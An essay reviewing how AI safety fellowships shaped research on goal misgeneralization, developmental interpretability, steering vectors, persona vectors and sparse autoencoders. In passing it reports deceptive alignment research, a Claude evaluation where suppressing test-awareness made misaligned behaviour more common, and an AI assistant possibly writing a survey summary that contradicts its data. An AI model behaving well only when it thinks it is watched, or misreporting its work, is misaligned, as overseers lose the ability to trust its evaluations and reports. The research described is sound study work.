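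The project followed someone else's agenda. But the suggestions had been public since 2019, and each training run took only about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a lack of money or equipment can't have held other people back. Nobody had found the time, or perhaps nobody had thought it worth the trouble because the result seemed obvious in theory. A camp of newcomers looking for a project was well suited to doing this work.

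Other researchers did build on the result. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere. This is weaker evidence of uptake than it looks, because Shah had already advised the camp's team and proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" to them. His group's paper also came out more than a year after the camp's and drew on it, so we can't tell from it whether the group would have produced similar demonstrations without the camp's work.

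### How geometry can reveal stages of training

The examples of the red doors and misplaced coins suggest that good behaviour in training reveals little about what a model has learned. Hubinger told Filan that researchers therefore need to understand which internal structures the training process favours. Developmental interpretability is one attempt to do this, by studying training as a process with stages and trying to detect when new structure forms inside a model. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes the theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks.

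Training tries to minimise a model's loss, a measure of its errors. In a simple statistical model, changing any of the parameters away from their best values makes the loss worse. Neural networks are different, because there are many ways to change the weights that leave the model's behaviour as it was. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much of this freedom there is around a trained model. Take all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region, and λ gives the rate:

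volume ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The full formula, which *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets out, also has a logarithmic factor.

In a toy model with two weights, *u* and *w*, and a loss of *u*² + *w*², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead just *u*², and *w* can be anything between −1 and 1, the region is a strip of area 4√ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that, in general, a model with *d* weights has a λ of *d*/2 when the data fix all of them, and that every free direction lowers λ.

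A lower λ indicates a simpler model, and two models with the same loss can have different values of λ. Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling settings near the trained weights. They have to choose how far to sample, because staying too close misses part of the region and going too far includes other solutions.

The main early result concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Hoogland (2024) reported in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* that this ability emerges in discrete stages, which his team could detect from the geometry around the weights without first deciding which skills to look for. The full paper, now called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), covers small language models and transformers that learn linear regression,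 a task in which a model sees examples of an unknown linear rule and has to apply it to a new input. The team used estimates of λ to divide training into stages, then tracked how the models' behaviour and internal structure changed during each one.

Small models are an easy test of the approach, and important structure could also form gradually, without clear stages. Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland directs, claims only that enough structure forms in stages for the approach to be useful. It was also unsure at first whether anyone could estimate quantities like λ in models large enough to matter. That work has since moved to models with billions of weights, but the 2026 paper on models of that size still describes obstacles to using geometry to tell when and where a particular mechanism forms.

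### A stream, two conferences and a mathematician

Hoogland says MATS was "the inflection point" that set him up as a technical AI safety researcher. According to his profile on the MATS home page, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a fellow in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. This led him to help organise two conferences, one on singular learning theory and alignment and the other on developmental interpretability. The research agenda came out of these conferences, according to the profile.

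Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had already given a similar account that July, when they introduced the agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They wrote that it had "grown out of a meeting" between people working on singular learning theory and people working on alignment, and they published the post to mark the end of the first summit. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was one of the four authors. When Hoogland and his colleagues announced Timaeus in October 2023, they credited Murfet with establishing the agenda it was contributing to.

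These accounts are consistent, and in none of them did the agenda originate at MATS. Watanabe supplied the theory, Murfet saw how it could be useful for alignment, and the two communities worked out the details at a conference. Much of the early technical work also came from Melbourne. The 2023 paper on estimating the learning coefficient had four authors, three at Murfet's university and one at Timaeus.

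Hoogland does seem to have got his question from Hubinger's stream. The stream was on deceptive AI, and Hubinger's 2019 paper includes a section on how deceptive alignment might develop during training, so a fellow there had good reason to start thinking about the subject. Hubinger later became an adviser to Timaeus.

AI Safety Camp brought together a team that produced its result as a camp project. MATS brought Hoogland into the field, and he then helped bring together the people who wrote the agenda. MATS's role was further from starting a research direction, although it may have mattered just as much. Murfet might have found his way to alignment researchers without Hoogland, but someone would still have had to organise the meetings.

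Developmental interpretability has become a small research area, whoever deserves the credit. Two reviews of the wider field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), have sections on it. The Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full time on it and closely related questions.

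### Belief states in a transformer

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex, study language models using computational mechanics, a branch of physics and mathematics about what an observer must track to predict a process.

A hypothetical machine is always in one of three hidden states, A, B or C, and prints a letter at each step. In state A, it prints "a" 80% of the time and "b" or "c" 10% of the time each. States B and C work the same way for "b" and "c". After each letter, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15.

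An observer who sees only the letters can't know the state, but can assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and it starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the machine prints "a", Bayes' rule changes the belief state to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and allowing for a possible change of state then gives (0.59, 0.205, 0.205). If the next letter is "b", the probabilities for the state that printed it become (0.242, 0.674, 0.084). The observer now thinks B is most likely, but A is still much more likely than C because of the earlier "a".

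The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token learns this pattern. The researchers trained one on the output of Mess3, a three-state machine whose belief states form a fractal. They recorded the high-dimensional activations in the final residual stream and looked for a linear projection onto a plane that would line up with the true belief states. They found one that closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match improved as the transformer's loss went down.

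A detailed fractal would be hard to get by luck, although some resemblance is to be expected when researchers know the pattern they are looking for and choose the projection to fit. The result suggests that the transformer represents how uncertain it should be about the process behind the text, as well as its best guess about the next token. It is harder to tell how far this carries over to ordinary language, where nobody knows the hidden states and there is no correct picture to compare with.

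There isn't enough evidence to credit an entry program with this finding. MATS lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni have co-founded, which implies that at least one founder went through the program. But the listing doesn't include names, dates or projects, so it doesn't establish that the belief-state research began at MATS or that the founders met there. The project's good fit with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, isn't evidence that the idea came from there either. Computational mechanics is also much older than either program. The work is better evidence of what people bring to AI safety from other fields.

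### How Apollo's founders got to know each other

The same MATS list includes Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, was in the same stream and cohort as Hoogland and credits MATS with Apollo's existence. He told MATS that founders need to trust each other, and that it is hard to find people with similar agendas whom you also enjoy working with. The program let him look for such people without committing to anything.

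This is more convincing than a general statement that the program was helpful, because it describes something that would be hard to get from a course or a short conference. People can seem impressive over a weekend, but it is much clearer how they work and whether they finish things after a couple of months in the same office.

Hobbhahn also published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability during this period, including work on double descent, in which a model's performance gets worse and then better again as the model grows. But he doesn't mention this work when he explains why Apollo depended on MATS. He credits the program for Apollo's team and makes no claim about where its research questions came from.

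## What later research did with steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Activation steering and sparse autoencoders both became standard subjects of interpretability research within about a year of the fellowship papers. Those papers were responsible for less of that growth than their dates suggest, because researchers picked up steering from several groups at once and seem to have learned about sparse autoencoders mostly from Anthropic's paper, not the one by Cunningham's team. Simpler methods have since outperformed both in direct comparisons. Those results bear on how useful the two methods are, but a project can start a large research direction even if the direction later disappoints.

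### What a citation is worth

The more than 400 citations of Arditi's paper on refusal show that many researchers know it, but not what they did because of it.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen ways of steering language models and detecting concepts in them. It cites Turner's GPT-2-XL paper and the Llama 2 paper in a list of seven works on steering. One of the methods it tests is the difference between two averages, which is also the core of the Llama 2 paper. *AXBENCH* credits this method to Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, which isn't improper, since the formula is older than both papers. But a citation count doesn't show whether a paper was cited as the source of a method or only as one of several works on the topic.

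Similarly, Wu and colleagues cite the paper by Cunningham's team as an example of detecting concepts without labelled data, but when they introduce sparse autoencoders, they cite five other papers, all from 2024, including the large studies by Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers often cite the latest or best-known version of a method, so early papers get less credit as the method improves.

Citation counts also rise as the field grows. If 2% of interpretability papers cited a certain work every year, its yearly citations would rise from 10 to 40 if the field grew from 500 papers a year to 2,000.

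### Who gets the credit for steering

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought nearly every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the bridge, then amplified it. The demonstration was very popular, and Turner responded by pointing out that he had predicted early on that steering would matter. He also wrote that the maze paper and the GPT-2-XL paper were "under-cited/-credited" and asked people to cite them.

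Andy Zou and colleagues published their representation engineering paper in October 2023. One admirer thought it might be the winning approach to alignment, partly because it could make a model honest or deceptive "by just adding in a vector to its activations". Turner's team had published the technique of adding vectors to activations five months earlier.

However, Golden Gate Claude is a poor example of missing credit, because its vector came from a trained autoencoder instead of a pair of prompts, and Anthropic held the feature at a fixed value instead of adding a set amount. AxBench also gives steering a different origin, in experiments that edit a network's activations to find out what they do and in the idea that networks store concepts along directions, which the paper traces back to 2013 research on word vectors. Some of the Stanford researchers behind AxBench had been doing such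 experiments since at least 2021 and would very likely have arrived at steering without Turner's stream.

By 2026, researchers often used steering without crediting anyone for it. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls adding a scaled steering vector "the typical approach". This is strong evidence that the research direction took hold, but it also means that citation counts won't show who started it.

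The methods spread partly through the researchers who had worked on them. Meg Tong, one of the four fellows on the Llama 2 paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 study on steering Claude's features to reduce social bias. One shared author is weak evidence of uptake, but researchers are one of the more reliable ways for a method to reach a laboratory.

### Persona vectors

The clearest continuation of the fellows' work is persona vectors, a method published in July 2025 for tracking and changing character traits in a model, such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). The paper's lead author, Runjin Chen, did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, as did Arditi, who had led the refusal project at MATS. Owain Evans was also an author.

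The user supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and a set of questions likely to bring it out. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers average its activations over the answers:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

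This is almost the same formula as in the Llama 2 paper. The main difference is that a language model writes the contrasting examples, so a new trait takes very little human effort.

The team also found that the dot product of a persona vector with the model's activations indicates whether the corresponding trait is about to appear. Comparing this value before and after finetuning shows whether training has shifted the model's character, which helps catch the kind of change that the emergent misalignment study found.

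One surprising use of steering vectors is to add the vector for a bad trait during training to prevent the model from acquiring that trait. Suppose a model's activations measure 1 along the sycophancy vector, but fitting new training examples full of flattery requires a 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the activations reach 3. If developers add 2 along the vector during training, the activations already measure 3, so fitting the examples requires little change to the weights in that direction. When the developers remove the vector after training, the measurement falls back to about 1.

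Persona vectors don't control every behaviour one might expect to go with a trait. *Emergent Persuasion*, an October 2025 study summarised in *All Publications* by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models try to persuade people unprompted. Steering with persona vectors did not reliably make them do this more, but finetuning on persuasion data did. Even models finetuned only on harmless persuasive text could become more likely to argue for something harmful or controversial. A developer who monitors only persona vectors could therefore miss such a change.

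The research on persona vectors shows that entry programs can sustain a research direction for several years, with the same fellow bringing ideas from one program to another. It is weaker evidence that the earlier projects changed what outsiders work on, because Arditi and Evans had both been involved in MATS.

Anthropic also used this kind of intervention when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, to find out whether the model behaved well only because it suspected one. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some of these tests. A prompt saying that the situation is real can't easily achieve the same effect, since a model that suspects a test has no reason to believe it.

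### Steering against prompting and finetuning

Most developers want to know whether steering does anything that a good prompt doesn't. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier steering benchmarks covered only a few methods on a very small scale. Their benchmark, AxBench, covers 500 concepts and two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The concepts come from the feature descriptions of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma models. Each concept had 144 short training examples, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For example, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while still doing what the user asked.

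A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and one with a 0 on any score gets 0 overall. This is a sensible way to score steering, because it is easy to make a model talk about bridges and nothing else. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each vector, picked the best one using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

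AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best finetuning method | 0.741 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
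| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, picked by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, picked with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |

Prompting beat every steering method on average, and the gap was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models. On the smaller one, prompting scored about 0.7, and the best steering method came close in one layer. On the larger one, prompting scored about 1.07, and no steering method scored above 0.63. Larger models follow instructions better but apparently don't become easier to steer. With every method, stronger steering also made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

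The difference between averages is a fairly rough version of what the fellows did with Llama 2. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept and the Gemma model itself wrote those without it, often in reply to different instructions, so the difference also includes any difference in the two models' writing styles. Rimsky's team used matched pairs to cancel out such differences, so the benchmark may well understate what their version can do. AxBench also tests each method by itself, so it doesn't contradict the Llama 2 paper's claim that steering adds to the effect of prompts and finetuning.

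Turner's team originally argued for activation addition partly on the grounds that it finds vectors without optimisation. ReFT-r1's score weakens that argument. ReFT-r1 uses optimisation to train a single vector both to detect a concept and to produce it, and its steering score is more than twice that of the difference between averages. Optimisation isn't enough by itself, though, since another method that trained a vector only to produce the concept had the lowest score, 0.026.

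AxBench is still good evidence that other researchers took up steering, because a group with no apparent tie to the fellowship projects built a large benchmark for it and then invented a better method. Its results also give developers little reason to use a steering vector when a prompt would work.

### Steering along a curve

A steering vector moves activations in a straight line. This works well if the model represents a property as a scale from less to more, but models represent some concepts in other shapes. Goodfire studied how Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. Its activations for the seven days form a rough circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. Its answers follow the same pattern, so when Monday is the most likely answer, Sunday and Tuesday are more likely than Thursday.

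In an idealised version, the days are evenly spaced on a circle with radius 1, and someone wants to steer the model from Monday to Friday. The steering vector is Friday's position minus Monday's. Adding half of it to Monday's position gives a point only 0.22 from the centre of the circle and nearer to the weekend than to Wednesday, even though Wednesday is halfway between Monday and Friday. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order.

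The real model behaves much like this. Steering along the curve shifted its answer smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line gave noisy results and sometimes made the model predict words that weren't days. Goodfire also searched for changes to the activations that would make the answers go through the week in order, and the resulting path had almost the same shape as the circle. The two paths needn't have matched, so this is decent evidence that the model uses the circle and doesn't merely contain it.

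Goodfire reports similar results for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. These concepts are unusually simple and have a known order. A user must find a curve before steering along it, and nobody knows what shape a model's representation of honesty has, or whether it has one.

This may explain some of the odd failures in the early work, such as vectors that worked in one direction but not the other, though nobody has shown that it does. Researchers have moved on from asking whether adding a vector has any effect to asking where in the model steering along a straight line is the wrong approach, which is a good sign for this research direction.

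### How sparse autoencoders became popular

In their 2022 report, researchers at Conjecture wondered whether sparse autoencoders would take too much computation on the largest models. By the middle of 2024, OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4 and Anthropic had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind trained a new design on a Gemma model with 7 billion weights, then released the Gemma Scope autoencoders for newer Gemma models. Researchers could then study a fairly capable model without training their own autoencoders. The Stanford team did this for AxBench, using feature descriptions from the public website Neuronpedia.

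The laboratories changed the method as they went. The original version fixed every feature's length at 1 so that training couldn't cheat the sparsity penalty. Anthropic's interpretability team described a neater solution in a 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where it publishes its research. It let features have any length and changed the penalty:

penalty = λ × sum over features of (activation × length of the feature)

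If a feature of length 1 is active at strength 2, it adds 2λ to the penalty. Stretching the feature to length 4 lets the activation fall to 0.5 with the same reconstruction. This would have reduced the old penalty to 0.5λ, but the new penalty stays at 2λ, so stretching features no longer lowers it. The team thought the new penalty was its most important change since "Towards Monosemanticity".

Anthropic was improving its own earlier design here, not the fellowship team's. According to another entry on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers first tried dictionary learning on very simple networks that classify handwritten digits. This was harder than they had expected, so they switched to language models, which led to their 2023 paper. That earlier attempt is one more reason to think that neither team needed the other.

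Most people who explain the method's popularity also start with Anthropic. In a retrospective comment on "Towards Monosemanticity", an interpretability researcher called sparse autoencoders one of the field's most important recent developments and said this was "in substantial part due to" that paper. The researcher cited the paper's evidence that the technique worked, its useful concepts and its practical advice on training. They also said that sparse autoencoders had shaped their own research, which is first-hand evidence about at least one person's choice of what to work on. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used Anthropic's paper to introduce the idea to a much wider readership.

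Nanda's advice to newcomers supports the same conclusion. In 2024, he recommended eight papers on sparse autoencoders and called "Towards Monosemanticity" the foundational one. He didn't include the September paper by Cunningham's team. The omission is striking because Nanda has mentored at MATS for years and would have had good reason to mention a MATS fellow's work.

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, is more generous to Cunningham's team and says that it and Anthropic's team both invented sparse autoencoders in 2023. But the post places Cunningham's team at Conjecture, whose researchers had in fact published the earlier report. So the fellow's paper gets credit for an invention it didn't make, the people who came closer to making it get none, and MATS disappears from the story.

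The September paper affected how people read Anthropic's. One commenter worried that Anthropic's features might look so tidy only because, in a one-layer model, they connect almost directly to the choice of next word. The September paper's results from deeper models reassured both the commenter and Anthropic. This is a useful contribution, but the commenter was already interested in the method because of Anthropic.

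### Fellows as a workforce

agarriga has another explanation for the method's popularity: Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". It is a bit flippant, but the record supports it. Between July 2024 and March 2025, Nanda put his name to 20 posts on the forum LessWrong, and 15 of them have sparse autoencoders in the title. They cover new designs, a benchmark, and questions such as whether an autoencoder trained on a base model still works after the model has learned to chat.

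Three of the eight papers on Nanda's reading list came from his own MATS fellows. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and colleagues worked on transcoders, a variant of autoencoders that learns a sparse replacement for one of a transformer's MLP layers. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, rather than only reconstructing the activations at one point as an ordinary autoencoder does, which makes it easier to follow how features affect one another. Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied autoencoders to attention layers and used them to work out roughly what every attention head in a small version of GPT-2 does.

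Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues looked for a way to test whether an autoencoder was good. They used indirect object identification, the task with the sentence about Alice and Bob, because researchers already knew roughly which features a model needs for it. They could therefore train a second dictionary with those features built in and use it as a standard. They then checked whether the autoencoder contained the expected features, and whether editing a few of its features could change the model's answer for one sentence into its answer for another. They couldn't be sure that their list of expected features was complete, but this was a much better check than looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly and judging whether they made sense.

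These fellows extended an existing agenda under a mentor who was enthusiastic about it, and they made it grow much faster than a few laboratory teams could have. This was a large contribution by MATS to sparse autoencoder research, probably larger than its share of the September 2023 paper, but it didn't start a new direction. It also made the field more dependent on Nanda's judgement, so it mattered a good deal when he changed his mind.

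### The case against sparse autoencoders

Some of the early doubts about the method came from people who had helped develop it. In June 2024, Robert Huben, a co-author of the September paper, published *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He thought it was great that the method worked on a full-scale commercial model. But he worried about naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, because most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Relying on the name would give someone a false sense of security, which would be more serious with a feature called "deception".

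Nanda also had reservations, warning in 2024 that Golden Gate Claude didn't show that an autoencoder was the best way to steer a model, and that people could probably steer models without one. He proposed testing the method against existing ones, which it should beat in a fair comparison on at least some real tasks if it was as useful as its supporters believed. By the end of the year, he had given an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), on how well the method worked and what its biggest problems were.

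His team at Google DeepMind ran such a test and reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. This problem is realistic because people who want to misuse a model will not stick to requests that its developers have thought of. There was also good reason to expect autoencoders to help, because a detector trained directly on activations might learn quirks of its training examples, while a feature that really represented harmfulness should carry over to new ones.

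The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, and the team announced in the title of its post that it was giving the research a lower priority. One of its members, Tom Lieberum, was the first author of the Gemma Scope paper. The result is more credible because researchers rarely publish evidence against a tool they have spent so much time on.

AxBench reported a similar result two months earlier. A feature picked by its description got a detection score of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference between averages. When the team used labelled examples to pick the best feature, the score rose to 0.917. Many of the autoencoders' features apparently worked but had misleading descriptions, which is also Huben's complaint. Picking features with labelled examples slightly lowered the steering score.

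A method that just counts words scored 0.914 on the detection test, so a detector could do well without capturing much of a concept's meaning. The concepts also came from automatically generated descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues say the poor results for autoencoders are partly due to these descriptions.

### Replies and rival methods

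One commenter on the DeepMind results thought it was a mistake to blame sparse autoencoders. The commenter argued that the results showed the limits of interpretability in general, on a task where there was never much reason to expect it to help. The commenter was disappointed by how researchers chose applications and wanted them to look for tasks where understanding a model's internals gives a real advantage.

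This is a reasonable objection to reading too much into one task. But people can use it to explain away any failure, unless they say in advance which tasks the method should work on. An AxBench co-author concedes in *Methodological disaster zone* that interpretability "is still figuring out what its true goals are". Without settled goals, it is hard to say what would count as success. Nanda's own test required a win on only some real tasks, and there is at least one candidate. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used autoencoders to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for matching patterns in text) in its code. They found that no other method they tried offered a better trade-off between preventing this and preserving the model's general abilities.

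Dan Hendrycks was harsher. In a passage quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, he suggests that sparse autoencoders may struggle because concepts are spread too widely across a network, or because the model's operations don't rest on "a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all". He co-wrote the representation engineering paper, so he was criticising a competing method. AxBench doesn't suggest that representation engineering is clearly better. Linear artificial tomography, a technique from the paper Hendrycks co-wrote, did slightly better than autoencoders at detection when both worked without labels, and slightly worse at steering.

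According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda has since gone from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to treating interpretability as one useful tool among many. Nanda said sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and hadn't lived up to expectations, though he still thought they were good at some things.

Discovery is the most plausible of these. Every method that beat autoencoders in AxBench needs someone to name the concept first, and all of them except prompting also need examples of it, so they don't help a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. When OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in 2025, it used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's features before and after the harmful finetuning, and found the misaligned persona, which nobody had known to look for. Joshua Engels and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders in 2024 to search language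 models for concepts that don't fit on a single direction, and the weekday circle was among the results.

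## What program records and alumni surveys show

The earlier sections cover some of the best-known projects from entry programs. MATS alone counts more than 200 papers, and looking only at the famous ones makes any program seem more inventive than it is. MATS has published extensively on how it chooses mentors, what its fellows work on and what alumni think they gained. Much of this is about careers, but it also helps explain where fellows' research questions come from.

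### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS fellows apply to mentors, so the choice of mentors largely determines what research the program can produce. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows.

MATS considered about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, and the 12 who were available rated the applications. They worked at AI safety nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of leading AI companies. Most of them rated only applicants in fields they knew, and a typical application got four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors had biases.

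MATS calls the process a "chain of trust", in which advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. This is sensible for an organisation whose staff can't be experts in every kind of safety research. But a mentor with an unusual idea has to convince several established researchers before any fellow can work on it. Experts can misjudge ideas, as Nanda did with the refusal paper he was supervising. Outsiders also can't easily tell how good the advisors are, because MATS described them only in aggregate. One reader said they learned very little from such statistics and asked for names.

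MATS can take credit for giving Turner fellows to work with, but it probably did not choose activation steering from a long list of rival ideas. For the summer 2023 cohort, it turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor. Ten of the 15 mentors, including Turner, Nanda, Sharkey and Evans, were returning from the previous winter. The program's research in those years mostly reflected who had volunteered to mentor.

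### The move away from interpretability

In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects were evaluations of what AI systems can do or demonstrations of how they might go wrong. About a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 52% of the fellows' presentations were on interpretability, including 37% on mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium.

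MATS decided that too much of its research was in mechanistic interpretability. For later cohorts, it planned to reduce that share and support more work on evaluations, on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and on control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. It also planned to recruit more AI governance mentors and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. It made these plans before the summer 2024 program, well before Nanda's team reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. MATS still considered interpretability worthwhile but wanted a better balance of research.

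The winter 2024–25 selection followed this plan. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the mentors MATS accepted than of the applicants, while those working on evaluations, oversight or control made up a larger share. Interpretability still had a larger share of the fellows than of the mentors. By 2026, MATS had grouped its streams into much broader tracks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven, including biosecurity, system security and a track for people who want to found organisations.

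A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* suggested that MATS's mentors, selection process and culture still favoured people who wanted to join the largest AI companies. The commenter compared MATS with ERA, another fellowship, where two thirds of the fellows would be working on governance or technical governance.

A program's choice of mentors can affect the whole field. When MATS was taking about 60 fellows per cohort, it estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in total. It worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field. A program can therefore influence what people work on without anyone in it having a new idea, which is a kind of agenda-setting but doesn't count as starting a new research direction.

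### What funders influence

One reader of MATS's report on its summer 2023 cohort worried that the program was favouring work with quick, visible results over more speculative and neglected research. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, disagreed in a reply. He said that the program mainly supported work on aligning AI systems built with current methods, and that projects that involved frequent experiments often had the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative agendas, he said, for their "exploration value", in case the field turned out to need a different approach.

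Kidd then listed some emerging or neglected agendas the cohort had worked on, including agent foundations (the theory of how ideal agents reason and act), cooperation between AI systems, and "the nascent 'activation engineering' approach our program helped pioneer". "Helped pioneer" is fair, since groups outside the program were working on similar methods.

In the same comment, Kidd wrote that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for more varied funding to support more speculative research. This is believable, since a program director has little to gain from publicly suggesting that his funders limit him.

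MATS turned away few mentors that summer, so funders can't have blocked many outright. Funders probably had more influence over the size of the program. MATS explained after the following winter that the number of fellows it could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that cohort's mentors. A mentor whom funders disliked could therefore reduce the number of fellows.

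Funders also influenced which projects continued. In 2024, MATS admitted fellows to its four-month extension based on their mentor's endorsement, their research plan and whether they had secured outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS treated such a grant as an independent judgement of the research. Forty-two fellows from the winter 2023–24 cohort applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, and 30 received grants. Open Philanthropy was also one of MATS's own donors. If one of these funders disliked a research area, fellows working on it would have found it harder to enter the program and to stay long enough to finish a paper.

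Funders have supported new ideas as well as held them back. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Turner's work on steering GPT-2-XL when steering was still an unusual technique that had worked in a maze-solving network.

### What alumni credit the program with

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and got 123 responses. The published analysis covers the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later. They gave these reasons for the program's effect on them:

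| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from the MATS team | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The numbers add up to 126, so some people gave more than one reason. None of the named reasons is about starting a research direction. An alumnus who had started one would have had to choose "Other" or describe it as an increase in skill, so the survey provides no evidence on whether MATS produces new directions.

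The survey's written summary doesn't match its table. The summary says connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and alumni mention skills less often, but skills come first in the table. The general point has some basis, since alumni mentioned résumés, connections and references 75 times in total. The summary also gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%.

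The table also has problems. It reports that 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, summer 2025, worked at an AI safety organisation and that 100% worked at a frontier lab (a leading AI company). Someone on a company's safety team might count as both, but the cohort was still running or had only just ended when the survey went out, so it is hard to believe that all of them already had such jobs. That column probably measures something else or contains an error.

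The analysis has no named author. It is one of 31 that MATS (2026) generated on 10 May 2026 to help redesign its selection process. They draw on applications and confidential ratings by mentors, so the author must have had access to MATS's internal data. Some of the wording, such as a note that a data problem was "Saved to project memory", suggests that an AI coding assistant may have done part of the work. That might explain why the summary contradicts the table above it. The front page is also inconsistent, stating that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings and then giving 34% for one cohort. The counts are probably more reliable than the conclusions drawn from them.

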